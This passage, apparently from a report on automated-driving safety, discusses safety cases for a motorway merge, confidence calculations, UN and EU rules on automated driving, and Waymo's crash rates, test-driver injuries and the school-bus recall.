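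Distelzweig and colleagues measured a similar effect with their self-play planner. It had almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself, but its collision rate among IDM drivers was about ten times as high. The gap did not close over 100 billion training steps, counting each simulated vehicle's steps separately. Adding comfort and lane-keeping to the reward did not help either. Training longer with the same kind of driver therefore does not replace training with different kinds.

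Using the same model for the planner and the simulated drivers can also make the planner look worse than it is. In Hagedorn and colleagues' tests, an IDM planner among IDM drivers had collisions and braked abruptly because neither the planner nor the simulated drivers responded to cars in the next lane. When SMART drove the other cars, the planner's score rose by as much as 12 points in some kinds of scene. Underestimating a planner's safety in this way is less dangerous than overestimating it.

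Developers can reduce the problem by testing with several traffic models, including at least one that wasn't used to train the planner or its predictor. The models also need to be built from different recordings, because two networks with different designs can both treat refusals as rare if they learned from the same drivers.

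## Safety cases and legal requirements

Simulation, calibration checks and proofs each support part of the judgement that an automated vehicle is safe enough to sell. A developer still has to explain how they fit together and which drivers they leave out, usually in a safety case, the structured argument mentioned earlier. Regulators increasingly demand safety cases, and in June 2026 a United Nations forum made them central to the first global rules for automated driving.

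### A safety case for the merge

Engineers often draw a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram with the main claim at the top. Lines lead down to narrower claims and then to evidence such as test reports, while boxes at the side hold the context and assumptions. In this example, the main claim is that the ego's merges create no unreasonable risk on the motorways in its ODD. The table gives four sub-claims, with invented figures, and its last column lists defeaters, which would undermine a sub-claim if true.

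| Subject | Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assumptions | At most 20% of drivers refuse to yield, and at most 2% speed up | Recordings of 5,000 merges at junctions in the ODD | Drivers refuse more often when they recognise an automated car |
| Prediction | Stated chances of refusal match what drivers do at every type of junction | Calibration test on merges kept out of training | At one type of junction the predictor says 20% and 60% refuse |
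| Planning | If the driver does not slow, the ego turns back before it crosses the line | Closed-loop tests with several traffic models, and track tests | The planner trained on the same driver models that the tests used |
| Monitoring | The company notices within a week if refusals become more common | Counts of abandoned merges from the fleet | The software logs refusals as ordinary changes of plan |

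The main claim does not follow even if all four sub-claims are true. A driver may slow down, wait until the ego is over the line, and then accelerate, when the ego may have no safe way back. No row of the table covers this driver. The developer needs a fifth sub-claim, that drivers who have started to yield hardly ever change their minds, and evidence to support it. Such a gap is easier to spot in a written argument than in a folder of test reports.

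*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem et al., 2025) recommends separating the argument about risk from the argument about confidence. In the merge, the risk argument would be that the ego vehicle turns back when the driver does not slow, and the confidence argument would give the reasons to trust the simulator that tested this. The paper also recommends separate parts for the company's development process, legal compliance and the background an outside assessor needs.

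Outsiders rarely see a complete safety case. Loba and colleagues observe that manufacturers' public safety reports often imply an argument without stating it. Aurora, which develops automated trucks, has published the structure of its argument but not the evidence for its claims.

### Where doubt enters the argument

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) distinguishes weaknesses in the specification, uncertainty in the technical system and uncertainty in the assurance argument.

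Specifications omit some of what people intend. For example, everyone may agree that the ego vehicle should merge considerately, but the specification contains only minimum gaps and braking limits. Burton and Herd call this difference the semantic gap. They attribute it partly to the complexity of traffic and partly to the transfer of decisions from a person, who understands the context, to a machine.

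Technical uncertainty comes from imperfect sensors and from models trained on incomplete data, so the predictor's 20% may be wrong. Assurance uncertainty is doubt about whether the evidence supports the developer's claims. Even if the 20% is right, a calibration test that covered only 50 merges doesn't give anyone good grounds for saying so.

The difference affects what a developer should do next. Running more tests reduces assurance uncertainty but doesn't make the vehicle safer. Retraining the predictor may make the vehicle safer, but it makes the old test results less relevant, so assurance uncertainty rises until the developer repeats the tests.

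Burton and Herd also use a scale of four levels from the economist Sheila Dow. Applied to the merge, the levels are:

1. Whether this driver will yield. This is chance, with the variance of 0.16 calculated earlier.
2. How precisely the data determine the 20%. With 1,000 recorded merges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17.5% to 22.5%.
3. Whether the evidence is complete. The 1,000 merges may all come from dry weekday mornings.
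4. Whether the description of the problem is right. "Yields or refuses" leaves out the driver who yields and then changes their mind.

Statistical methods work well for the first two levels. At the fourth, developers can no longer get reliable numbers and have to rely mostly on judgement. Burton and Herd conclude that a sound safety case needs both qualitative argument and measurements, and that developers must keep revising it after the vehicle is on the road.

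### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Some researchers want to calculate how much confidence a whole safety case deserves. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, do this with subjective logic, which describes an opinion about a claim with three numbers:

belief + disbelief + uncertainty = 1

Uncertainty here is the share of the opinion that the evidence has not yet committed either way. If *r* observations support the claim and *s* contradict it, then

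belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

With no observations, uncertainty is 1. Suppose a developer stages 98 test-track merges in which the other driver refuses to yield, and the ego vehicle turns back safely in 97 of them. Belief is then 0.97, disbelief 0.01 and uncertainty 0.02. If a second developer stages only eight merges and all go well, belief is 0.80, disbelief 0 and uncertainty 0.20.

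The method turns an opinion into a probability by dividing the uncertainty according to a base rate, which is the probability one would assign without evidence. For a yes-or-no claim, the base rate is often 0.5. The first developer's probability of success is then 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.98. The second's is lower, at 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.90, because its record, though perfect, gives less reason for confidence.

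Herd and colleagues then combine opinions. A safety case usually promises something on certain assumptions, so they ask for evidence about the assumptions, about what the system does when they hold, and about what it does when they fail. The probabilities combine as

P(safe) = P(assumptions hold) × P(safe if they hold) + P(they fail) × P(safe if they fail)

Suppose the other driver has a 0.90 probability of staying within the assumed limits, and the ego has a 0.98 probability of being safe with such drivers. If nobody has tested the ego with drivers outside the limits, the opinion about its safety with them is entirely uncertain and counts as 0.5. The overall probability that the ego is safe is then 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.93. Eight successful tests with drivers outside the limits would raise the 0.5 to 0.90 and the overall probability to 0.97. Without those tests, perfect performance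 with drivers inside the limits would raise the overall probability only to 0.95. The full method also carries the uncertainty through the calculation, and Herd and colleagues judge the main claim by the lower end of its 95% range.

Their worked example concerns perception, not planning. They trained a network to recognise German traffic signs and used a measured detection rate of 98% to assess the claim that it does not miss signs for construction sites. A planner would be harder to assess this way because the ego vehicle's movements change how the other driver behaves, whereas a photograph of a sign stays the same whatever the network does. A success with one version of the planner may therefore not count as evidence for the next.

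The formulas also count observations without accounting for their relevance. A million simulated merges among IDM drivers would reduce the uncertainty to about two in a million, although no IDM driver ever refuses on purpose. An estimated failure probability of 10⁻⁷ still takes about 10 million tests, because the estimate after *n* tests without a failure is 1/(*n* + 2). Burton and Herd criticise numerical confidence scores more generally, because the scores require a reliable value for each part of the argument and people have to supply many of those values by judgement.

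### The objection that a safety case finds what it looks for

Safety case writers want to show that the vehicle is safe, and people tend to notice evidence for what they already believe (confirmation bias). In the merge, supporting evidence is easy to find because four out of five drivers yield. At one junction 60% of drivers refuse to yield, but an engineer who trusts the predictor may dismiss that figure as a recording error. The developer also has a commercial reason to finish the argument, and a neat diagram can make a weak argument look convincing.

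One reply is to make the search for defeaters part of the work. Loba and colleagues include such challenges and independent reviews among the measures a developer should document. But the developer's own staff may list only defeaters they expect to rule out.

Independent reviewers have less reason to protect the argument, though they depend on what the developer shows them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, argues that judgments of a company's internal processes always depend on who makes them, even when the reviewer is a third party. Its members would have to pay for such reviews, but the point is fair, because two competent reviewers could disagree about whether 5,000 recorded merges are enough.

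A better protection is to define a measurement for each defeater and set its limit before the data arrive. *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for deriving such measurements, called safety performance indicators, from the claims in a safety case, and demonstrates it on a system for construction zones.

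The indicator for the merge could be the share of drivers who refuse. Suppose a fleet attempts 1,000 merges a day and the true share rises from 20% to 25%. The standard error of one day's figure is about 1.3 percentage points, so the change would usually be obvious within a day, long before it led to a crash. If the safety case already sets 22% as the share that defeats the claim, the developer cannot easily dismiss the result.

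Indicators are less reliable for judging single events. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a European Commission test from October 2026 on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Time to collision separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.832 (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect), meaning that a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a random piece of normal driving 83% of the time. Because normal driving is far more common than crashes, most alarms set off by such a measure would be false.

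### Standards for the argument and its contents

Several published standards help developers build a safety case or judge one. They are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them.

- ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard described earlier, has developers analyse the system, modify it and test it again to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, as Patel and colleagues explain.
- ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems at SAE levels 3 and 4.
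- ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It calls for an actual argument that connects the evidence to the claim, and not just a collection of test results.
- UL 4600 contains criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable. It does not prescribe a way to construct one.

None of the four specifies how many drivers will refuse to yield, so a developer who underestimates that number can follow every procedure correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

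### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two closely related regulations on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate treaty, whose members include the United States and write such rules into their own law. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both apply to systems at SAE level 3 and above.

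UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes manufacturers' main duties. They must have an audited safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks from the first design until the last vehicle is retired. They must test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that the test methods are credible, which for a simulator raises the validation problems described earlier. The results go into a safety case. After launch, manufacturers must monitor the vehicles and report how they perform. They must also equip the vehicles to store safety-relevant data.

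The rules require the vehicle to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. They contain no numerical pass mark, and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes the same point about the January draft.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it becomes law six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected this to take about a month. The global regulation has no such waiting period, but it has no effect on manufacturers until a country adopts it. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, explains that each country is expected to begin incorporating all or part of the text, and must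 give written notice of the reason if it cannot.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adoption but criticised several points in the draft. It objected that the draft goes into the qualifications of individual simulation staff but gives no benchmark for how much validation is enough. It also objected to the rule that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", arguing that no driving system can meet an absolute ban.

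That second objection depends on what "cause" means. In the earlier RSS example of a rear-end crash after a 70 m merge, either the human or the ego was responsible, depending on the assumed reaction and braking values. Regulators will face the same question, and the Alliance notes that the draft acknowledges that causation can be complex.

Regulators are still working out the details. GlobalAutoRegs lists a guidance document, dated 13 November 2026, that went to the World Forum's session that month. It covers safety-case structure, evidence, test methods and monitoring after launch. In October, Japan proposed reviewing how the rules should treat end-to-end systems, because their decisions are hard to inspect, reproduce and trace after an accident. Japan plans to identify the issues first and draft amendments later, so a developer whose planner has no readable belief does not yet know what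 extra evidence regulators may want.

### Who the competent and careful driver is

The Alliance complains that the standard of a competent and careful driver gives no baseline to measure against. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets the manufacturer choose the baseline. The approach can be based on a reference driver, on behaviour, or on a combination of the two, with no order of preference. The manufacturer must explain its choice and account for national differences. If it uses data on a population of drivers, it must select and interpret the data appropriately.

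A reference driver could be a model with a set reaction time and braking rate. The developer would run the model and the ADS through the same encounters and check that the ADS avoids every crash the model avoids. A behaviour-based approach could instead list what careful people do. In the merge, they signal first, leave the driver behind time to react, and give up if that driver does not make room.

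Both approaches leave much to the developer. Suppose a car cuts in ahead of the ADS, which is closing on it at 60 km/h. A reference driver who takes half a second longer to react closes another 8 m of the gap before braking. That driver crashes in cut-ins that a quicker one would avoid, so the ADS has an easier standard to meet. But when the ADS merges ahead of another car, assuming that the driver behind reacts slowly makes the standard stricter, because the ADS has to leave more room. An assessor who sees a reaction time of "1.5 seconds" in a safety case therefore has to check which driver it describes before deciding whether the figure is cautious.

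The 2023 version of *UN Regulation No. 157* covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It allows speeds up to 130 km/h and includes rules for lane changes. Such a system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation's guidance on critical scenarios uses models of a human driver to decide what is preventable. If the modelled driver could have avoided the crash, the system must avoid it too. Otherwise, the system only has to make the crash less severe.

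Simple reference models of this kind do nothing until they identify a danger, then brake fully. A careful driver often eases off or steers away when a neighbouring car drifts towards the line, so a system that only matches such a model could be less careful than a good driver. Regulation 157 partly addresses this by separately requiring anticipatory behaviour, for example towards cars that cut in, but such behaviour is harder to test than a braking response.

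A reference driver describes only how well the ADS should drive, so to test a merge, the developer also needs assumptions about the human driving the other car.

### What European law assumes about other drivers

The EU has gone furthest in writing down assumptions about how other people behave on the road. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles and trucks that run between depots, and specifies how other people may behave in several encounters.

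| Other road user | Behaviour the ADS must handle |
|---|---|
| Driver ahead | Brakes as hard as the car can, if nobody has cut in |
| Driver or cyclist who cuts in | Enters the lane with at least a minimum time to collision |
| Driver with priority on a road the ADS turns into | Takes 1.5 s to react, and must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² |
| Pedestrian crossing in clear view, in town or on a rural road | Crosses at up to 5 km/h |
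| Cyclist crossing in clear view, in town or on a rural road | Crosses at up to 15 km/h |

For vehicles that cut in, the ADS must avoid a collision whenever

TTC ≥ *v*_rel/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

TTC is the time to collision when the other vehicle is more than 30 cm into the lane, and *v*_rel is the closing speed. The ADS needs *ρ* = 0.1 seconds to start braking and a further *τ* = 0.3 seconds to reach its full braking rate of *β* = 6 m/s².

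The formula divides the distance the ADS needs to match the other car's speed by the closing speed, *v*_rel, to give a time. The ADS first closes on the other car at *v*_rel for 0.1 seconds. The brakes then take 0.3 seconds to build up, which has roughly the same effect as a delay of half that time. Constant braking then removes the closing speed over a distance of *v*_rel²/(2*β*).

At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the threshold is 16.7/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 m. If the other car cuts in closer than that, the law does not require the ADS to avoid the crash. The requirement also applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in, so it does not cover a car that appears suddenly from behind a lorry.

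For a bus with standing passengers, the same closing speed gives 3.63 seconds. The calculation allows the bus to brake at only 2.4 m/s² when a car cuts in, presumably because harder braking could throw people to the floor. This reduces the danger to the passengers but gives the people in that car less protection.

The formula works only if the other driver keeps a steady speed after cutting in. If that driver brakes at once, 1.64 seconds is not enough. The separate rule about a braking car ahead excludes cases in which someone has just cut in, so neither rule sets a value for a driver who cuts in and then brakes. This is a familiar hazard on busy roads, and the manufacturer has to cover it among its own scenarios.

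In the running example, the ego merges into the other driver's lane. The EU's rule for turning into a road with priority traffic gives some idea of what this requires. Suppose the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 3 m/s². At a closing speed of 3 m/s, the time to collision must be at least 1.5 + 3/(2 × 3) = 2 seconds to avoid a crash. The merge starts with a time to collision of 10 seconds and ends with 6 seconds if the driver holds 28 m/s, so the margin is large.

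If the driver accelerates at 1.5 m/s² instead, the closing speed after four seconds is 9 m/s. The required minimum time to collision is then 1.5 + 9/(2 × 3) = 3 seconds, but the actual time is only two thirds of a second. The rule requires that the time to collision never fall below the minimum, but it doesn't specify how much acceleration to assume from the other driver. A developer who assumes constant speed would therefore accept a merge that one who allows for acceleration would reject.

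The 2-second figure corresponds to a gap of only 6 m, whereas RSS required 54 m or 102 m for the same merge. Most of the difference arises because RSS allows for the ego braking at 8 m/s² just after it merges, while the 2-second calculation assumes it continues at 25 m/s. For joining a motorway, the EU regulation refers to the lane-change rules in Regulation 157, which include a critical distance to the vehicle behind that depends on the automated vehicle's speed.

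The figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, used earlier to calculate how much test driving a developer would need, comes from a footnote in the EU regulation. The Commission gives it as an indicative target for bringing a system to market, based on accidents involving cars, lorries, buses and coaches. A manufacturer may use a different measure if it can show that doing so leads to no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

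These provisions are still current. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation from 24 March 2026 but left the cut-in formula, the 0.72 seconds and the 10⁻⁷ unchanged. Most of the new text concerns automated valet parking, where speeds may not exceed 30 km/h and the ADS must avoid every collision with road users who cut in or cross its path, however short the time to collision. Such a strict requirement is more practical at parking speeds because a car can stop within a few metres.

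### How the United States, Britain and China differ

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal safety standards must set objective, measurable requirements. The Alliance argues that a safety case fits this system poorly because it regulates how a company works instead of how the vehicle performs. The United States helped write the global regulation, but NHTSA would need its own rule-making to adopt any of it. For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency opened a year-long public consultation on 31 July 2026, with safety cases among the possible topics. American federal law therefore does not specify what a developer should assume about a driver who refuses to yield.

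Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the standard of "careful and competent" human drivers, which is nearly the same as the standard in the UN rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records that Britain also proposed the flexible approach to defining such a driver in the UN guidance.

China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). More detail makes it easier for an assessor to check a vehicle against the rule, but it also gives developers a reason to concentrate on the scenarios the rule lists.

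### What the manufacturer still has to assume

Even the EU's list fixes only a few values. Manufacturers have to devise their own scenarios for everything else, covering reasonably foreseeable critical situations. Under the regulation, they should support their assumptions with evidence such as recorded driving and accident studies, and the values for critical scenarios should not be limited to those in existing databases. This is sensible because recordings such as highD include few extreme events, but developers still have to decide how far beyond the data to go. Standards such as IEEE 2846 identify which assumptions to consider, but not how common each kind of driver is.

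A manufacturer may also use values other than the EU's if it documents its reasons and shows that the vehicle remains free of unreasonable risk. In-service monitoring then has to support the values the manufacturer chose.

No rule discussed here specifies what share of drivers a developer must assume will refuse to yield. One developer could assume 5% and another 20%, and both could pass the same cut-in test. The approval authority might question the lower figure when it reviews the safety case, but it would need data from similar roads to show that the figure is wrong.

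The EU's recording rules require only some of those data. The ADS must log every lane change it abandons, with the time, the place and, where appropriate, the reason. However, it must store the start and end of a lane change only if an emergency manoeuvre, a collision, an abandoned lane change or a crash-recorder trigger follows within 30 seconds. An authority could therefore count the merges the ego abandoned, but could not calculate their share of all merges unless the manufacturer also recorded the uneventful ones.

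## What the record of driverless fleets shows

Researchers can compare a driverless fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers on the same streets. Nearly all the usable evidence comes from Waymo, because other operators publish little or nothing about how far their vehicles travel without a human driver.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The table compares its crashes, including those that were the other party's fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The last column gives rough 95% intervals, calculated from the crash counts by treating the human figures as exact.

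| Crashes | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any injury, vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Any injury, rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Any injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
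| Any injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. The smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes, which make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but only 17% of human drivers' injury crashes.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed Waymo study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the first 56.7 million miles and also found the largest reduction at junctions. Waymo did both the driving and the analysis, but it publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes so that others can repeat the calculation.

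### What counts as a human crash

Companies have had to report even minor scrapes, which human drivers often don't report. Comparisons that ignore this difference can produce absurd results. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites a study of 42 crashes in California from 2014 to 2016, when the state required companies to report damage of any amount. The study claimed that automated vehicles were 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers.

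Waymo focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which people are less likely to leave unreported. It also raises the human injury crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, instead classified crashes by whether a reasonable person would have reported them to the police, judging from the companies' descriptions. From 2021 to 2024, 64 crashes met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less common.

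The two analyses use very different human benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo's figure includes the correction for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is 90% below the human benchmark by its own method and 76% below by the IIHS method.

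Empty cars explain some of the reduction in injuries. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles had nobody inside. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as crashes that caused injuries.

Insurance claims are a further check, since they depend partly on who was liable. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% less frequent than those for drivers in general and 90% less frequent than those for people driving the newest cars. Waymo collaborated on this comparison too.

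None of these benchmarks represents the "competent and careful" driver of the UN rules, because the human averages include people who were drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo has a model of a sober, attentive driver, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they cover.

The evidence for other fleets is much thinner. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* reports an estimate by the news site Electrek that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers. The estimate covers about 14 crashes over about 800,000 miles and does not use a matched local benchmark, so it cannot be compared with Waymo's figures.

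### Too few miles to compare deaths

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistical test of its fatal crash rate, and it reports deaths together with serious injuries. The IIHS data allow a rough check. Human drivers in the study areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Waymo had no fatal crashes in its 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same result.

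At the human rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo has classified three crashes as causing serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. Even if all three were, a fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. The mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths.

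Waymo also cites simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results support the claim that the system could prevent deaths, but they have the usual weakness of simulation, since the real people never had the chance to react to the automated car.

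A single death can also be weak evidence about the planner. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), Dallas police said in August that a car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, so it could include a death like this even if no planner could have prevented it.

### Who runs into whom

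Teoh and colleagues found that in two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front twice and were hit from behind 13 times. Their rate of hitting the vehicle in front was 91% below the human rate. Their rate of being hit from behind was 40% below the human rate, but the 95% interval runs from 65% below to 3% above, so the true difference could be zero.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined crashes from every operator that reports to the American regulator. Jang compared how often a group of vehicles struck others with how often it was struck, a ratio that requires no mileage data. For human drivers as a whole, the ratio is 1. For driverless vehicles in rear-end crashes involving a visible injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, it was 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), so they struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. Without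 Waymo, the ratio was 0.143, with a wider interval of 0 to 0.45.

The operators write the crash descriptions, so the descriptions may favour their vehicles. Jang had a language model read them, and it identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed the automated vehicle striking the other. Jang therefore used the points of contact. Teoh and colleagues relied on the descriptions, so their count of two may be too low. Even if they missed as large a share as the model did, the true count would be about seven, and the resulting rate would still be only a third of the human rate.

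Other drivers also cause many of the remaining crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 injury or airbag crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found serious mistakes by other drivers in many of them. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes they studied.

### Whether sudden braking contributes

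The driver behind may be legally responsible for a rear-end crash even if the car in front helped to cause it. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 13 m/s in town, with another car 13 m behind at the same speed. The other driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the ego vehicle brakes at 3 m/s², the cars stay at least 6 m apart. If it brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there, the driver behind would need a gap of 23 m to stop in time, and so hits the ego vehicle.

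If Waymo's cars often braked hard, they might be hit from behind more often than human drivers, and the IIHS figures don't show this. But a car that monitors traffic closely and leaves plenty of room ahead should rarely need to brake hard, so it should be hit less often than human drivers are. Even with a 40% reduction, smoother braking could therefore have prevented some of the remaining crashes.

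Jang looked for such an effect by checking whether the vehicles were stationary at impact. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65% of driverless vehicles and 6% of human-driven ones were stationary. In rear-end crashes, 52% of driverless vehicles and 65% of human-driven ones were. Jang concludes that the data do not show abrupt braking distorting the rear-end result. This is weak reassurance, because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the one behind hits it.

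The comparison omits some of the harm caused by bad braking or merging, because Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle. It does this to match the way police record human crashes. If a Waymo vehicle cut in and the driver behind swerved into a third car, that crash would not be counted.

### How people treat automated cars

Other drivers may behave differently when they recognise an automated car. They might give it more room, or cut in because they expect it to yield. The public evidence on this is close to anecdotal. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board and reports only one case of the Waymo car running into a vehicle ahead, which occurred in simulation. Another driver had cut in and braked immediately, which the paper calls "consistent with antagonistic motive". The EU's cut-in formula sets no value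 for this case.

One such event cannot establish a trend. The crash comparisons cannot either, because they combine the behaviour of other drivers with that of the automated car. A better test would compare how often drivers refuse to make room for an automated car and for a human-driven car that moves the same way at the same junctions. Until someone runs this test, the first defeater in the merge safety case, that drivers refuse more often when they recognise an automated car, remains unresolved.

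The data also do not show whether operators have made their planners more assertive. Waymo's public downloads cover miles, crashes and human benchmarks, but not the gaps its cars accept or how often they abandon a lane change. A planner could become much more assertive without any visible change in those files until crashes increased.

### Injured test drivers and reported close calls

Braking can also hurt people without a collision. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, summarises records that the news site TechCrunch obtained from the American workplace safety agency. The records list at least 24 injuries to test drivers after sudden braking or swerving in 2024 and 2025, at Waymo and at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Waymo's contractor Transdev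 reported 11 of these injuries in 2025, mostly from hard braking.

The injuries are on record, but their causes are less certain. Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026 when the system detected things that were not there. Their allegation describes a perception error more than an over-cautious judgement about another driver. In another case, a Waymo may have been right to brake as hard as it did for children in its path, but the test driver needed 175 days off work.

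The 24 injuries do not give a rate without the number of miles driven, but they do show that emergency stops carry their own risk. A planner that brakes in every uncertain situation moves some of the danger to the vehicle's own passengers and to the driver behind.

Reports of close calls are even harder to assess. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation of complaints, lawsuits, police reports and videos that describe hundreds of incidents, including failures to yield to pedestrians and near misses with cyclists and schoolchildren. One cyclist is suing over brain and spine injuries she says she suffered when she hit Waymo cars obstructing a bike lane. Waymo told CNN that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its rides.

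Maxwell also recalls a power cut in San Francisco during which many Waymo cars stopped and stayed where they were. This is clearer evidence of excessive caution than the braking injuries, although the power cut, not another driver, triggered it.

These complaints and Waymo's low injury rates can both be accurate, because a near miss leaves no crash report. The IIHS study had only three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, and its interval runs from 62% below the human rate to 269% above it. Waymo's later count of nine injury crashes with cyclists, against 65 for human drivers, is much stronger evidence that its cars injure fewer cyclists, but it does not show whether they pass cyclists at a comfortable distance.

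In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA opened an investigation and recorded that, according to Waymo, the child's injuries were minor. Waymo says its car braked faster than a human probably would have. The collision still raises the question of misjudgement, because a careful driver might already have been going more slowly with children and a crossing guard nearby.

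### A fix that also needed testing

Changing a planner's behaviour can create new errors, as Waymo found with school buses. American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of why some of its cars stopped and then drove on. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. The updated system sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus. The car then moved off because of an older feature designed to keep Waymo's cars out of the way of priority vehicles.

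Waymo validated a correction, installed it by 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the regulator opened a query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified came after the correction. The query will examine whether the correction was adequate and is not a finding that it failed. The period after the correction was much longer than the period before it, so the rate of incidents did not necessarily rise.

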